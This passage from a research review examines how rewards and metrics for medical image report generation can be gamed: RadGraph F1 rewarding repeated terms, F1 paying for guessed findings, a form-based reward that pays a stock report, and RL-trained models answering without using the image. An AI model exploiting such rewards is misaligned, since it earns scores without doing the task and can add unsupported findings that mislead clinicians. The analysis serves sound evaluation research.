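Another weakness of RadGraph F1 is that it can score a string of repeated medical terms above a readable, correct report. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a correct report on a normal radiograph scores 0.500, while a report made up of phrases such as "lungs lungs clear clear" scores 0.750. BLEU ranks the correct report higher, at 0.167 against 0.029.

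That illustrative pair does not show that models learn to write this way. When Guo and colleagues trained a model with RadGraph F1 as the reward, its F1 for 14 conditions rose slightly, from 0.474 to 0.480. A BLEU-4 reward raised it to 0.506. Precision on positive findings rose from 0.526 to 0.569, so the share of these findings that the reference did not support fell from about 47% to 43%. Most of this gain in precision depended on a refinement that adjusts how far each report may move the model from its earlier behaviour, without which precision was 0.528.

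Any reward based on F1 can also pay for guesses. If m findings match, and the generated and reference reports contain g and r findings, then

F1 = 2m / (g + r)

For a fixed reference length, adding a finding to a generated report raises the expected F1 if the finding's chance of being in the reference exceeds half the current F1. If the generated and reference reports each have four findings and two match, the F1 is 0.5. Adding a finding with a 30% chance of being right raises the expected F1 to 2 × 2.3 / 9, or 0.51, although 70% of such additions would be wrong. RadVLM's short reports show that models do not always respond to this incentive to add findings.

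Other rewards pay directly for the form of a report. Adewuyi, Obayi and colleagues (2026), in *DobicVLM*, trained MedGemma-4B with this one:

reward = 0.30 × headings + 0.30 × anatomical terms + 0.35 × overlap + 0.05 × length

The first term is 1 if the report has the required headings, including "Comparison", and 0 otherwise. The second is the share of a fixed list of anatomical terms that the report mentions. Overlap is the ROUGE-L between the report's impression and the reference impression, and the length term is highest when the length is within a set range. A single stock report could earn 0.65 out of 1.00 for every patient, without counting any overlap with the reference impression. It would get full credit for mentioning the lungs even if it described them wrongly.

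This fixed part of the reward has less influence as training progresses. Once all the reports in a group have the right headings, terms and length, they all receive the same 0.65, which cancels out when training subtracts the group average. Which reports become more likely then depends on the overlap term. That term is based on the patient's reference report, but it has the usual weaknesses of ROUGE-L.

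Four doctors, two of them radiologists, rated the reports on 69 new cases. The acceptance rate for freedom from hallucinated findings was 68.8% for the original MedGemma and 65.1% for DobicVLM. Adewuyi and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have led the model to add unsupported details. The difference is small, and DobicVLM also had ordinary fine-tuning on about 1,000 reports, so the reward may not be the cause. DobicVLM's acceptance rate for the accuracy of the impression was slightly higher than MedGemma's, at 27.2% against 26.3%.

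### Does reinforcement learning make models use the image less?

Rewards for correct answers have a similar weakness, because a model can earn them by getting better at guessing from the text. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, March 2026) tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 100 questions from each of four medical benchmarks. One was the original model, one was trained by reinforcement learning on medical questions without images, and one was trained the same way on questions with images from PMC-VQA, a set built from figures in medical papers. The last row of the table comes from a follow-up in July.

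| | Original | Trained without images | Trained with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, correct image | 56.5% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
| Accuracy, shuffled image | 43.8% | 45.8% | 48.8% |
| Answers that changed after shuffling | 48.2% | 50.0% | 39.8% |
| Accuracy, no image | 34.5% | 47.0% | 54.8% |

Training with images raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, or about nine questions out of 400, but the model changed its answer less often when given the wrong image. The same answer can be correct for both images, so Zafar and colleagues go too far in concluding that 60.2% of the model's answers ignored the image.

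The results on PMC-VQA are more convincing. Training raised accuracy from 50% to 57% with the correct image and from 25% to 44% with a shuffled one. Much of what the model learned therefore worked without the right image. The model had trained on questions from the same benchmark, so it could easily have learned patterns in their wording.

On PathVQA, the model trained without images answered 65% of the questions correctly with shuffled images and 56% with the correct ones. The test had only 100 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of supplying the correct image runs from a loss of 21 points to a gain of 5. That range includes zero, so the result doesn't show that the correct images confused the model.

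The July follow-up, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026), found no significant gain in accuracy or in its measures of image use for either trained model. Its scores for the three models match the March ones almost exactly, so it appears to reuse the same answers and is not an independent replication. The March paper describes the shuffled images as other images from the same benchmark, but the July paper describes them as the original images with their patches rearranged, so it is unclear what the models received.

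The new result in July was the accuracy without any image. The model trained with images scored 54.8%, four points below its score when shown the images, while the original model fell from 56.5% to 34.5%. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The trained model may rely more on the text, or it may be more likely to answer when the image is missing.

### Rewarding a change of answer

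In July, Zafar and colleagues also tried to directly reward the model for using the image. For each training question, they found a similar image with a different correct answer. Their model, CORAL, earned 1 point for a correct answer with the original image and another 0.5 if its answer changed when they swapped the images.

CORAL's accuracy was 63.3%, 6.7 points above the original model (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 12.5). The share of questions it got wrong with the correct image but right with a shuffled one fell from 14.0% to 6.0%. However, although the reward was meant to discourage unchanged answers, CORAL gave the same answer after shuffling on 69.8% of questions, compared with 51.8% for the original model. CORAL was also trained on questions from three of the four test benchmarks, which may explain part of the gain in accuracy. The test used short answers, so it can't show whether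 CORAL would invent fewer findings in a report.

### Metrics that use the image

*RadSEM* (2026), itself a text-based metric, notes that metrics with access to the image can check whether the image supports a finding, not only whether two reports agree. A reference report can contain statements that no single image supports, such as "unchanged since yesterday", and a text comparison gives a higher score to a model that invents the same phrase.

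*Image-aware Evaluation of Generated Medical Reports* (Dawidowicz, Hirsch and Tal, 2024) introduces VLScore, a metric that compares a generated report with both the image and a reference report. It converts all three into points in the same feature space and calculates the area T of the triangle between them. The score is 1 − T/890, with a minimum of zero, so three points close together score well. But if the two reports have identical features, the triangle has no area and the score is a perfect 1 whatever the image shows, so VLScore would not catch an error that both reports share.

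On ReXVal, VLScore's rank correlation with the radiologists' error counts was 0.718, compared with 0.515 for RadGraph F1 and 0.345 for BLEU-4. Dawidowicz and colleagues counted all types of error together and compared reports across patients. Schwartz and colleagues later found that report length alone correlates at 0.546 with the error counts when reports from all patients are pooled. VLScore's high correlation is therefore weak evidence that it detects hallucinated findings.

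Two image-based methods have been tested on false findings. Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports*, trained a network to predict whether a radiograph supports a finding and where the finding is. They created false examples by reversing a true finding, moving it or replacing it with another. The network classified 90% to 94% of findings correctly across four collections.

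Most of the examples were false, which makes these figures less impressive. If the test sets had the same balance as the full collections, always answering "false" would score about 92% on one collection, where the network scored 94%, and 73% on another, where it scored 90%. Some false findings may also have been recognisable from the text alone, since a randomly chosen rare disease is unlikely to be present. The study does not compare the network with a version that never receives the image.

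Mahmood and colleagues then used the network to score seven report generators without reference reports. Its scores agreed almost perfectly with scores based on the correct findings and locations, with a concordance of 0.997. However, these were average scores for each generator on each collection, so the agreement doesn't show how reliably the network catches an individual false finding. The network also can't detect omissions, and its developers leave its use in training to future work.

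RadRef, the metric by Schwartz and colleagues, asks MedGemma-27B two opposite questions about each finding: whether it is present and whether the chest is free of it. If p and a are the probabilities of answering "yes" to each, the basic estimate that the finding is present is

½ × (p + 1 − a)

If a model answers "yes" to both with a probability of 90%, the estimate is 50%, so a general tendency to say "yes" cancels out. The estimate rises if another model repeatedly mentions the finding when describing the image. A separate score, RadRef-FF, counts the findings a report states despite an estimated probability below 25%.

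When RadRef-FF gave two ReXVal reports different scores, it rated the one with fewer false findings better 86.7% of the time. But its rank correlation with the false-finding counts, which takes ties into account, was only 0.32. On the generated reports, it agreed with the two readers 53.4% and 61.7% of the time, well below CRIMSON, which does not use the image.

The method's main weakness is that it relies on other vision-language models to judge the image. Asking opposite questions does not cancel a language prior about a particular disease, so RadRef could accept an invented effusion if MedGemma has the same prior that led the other model to report it.
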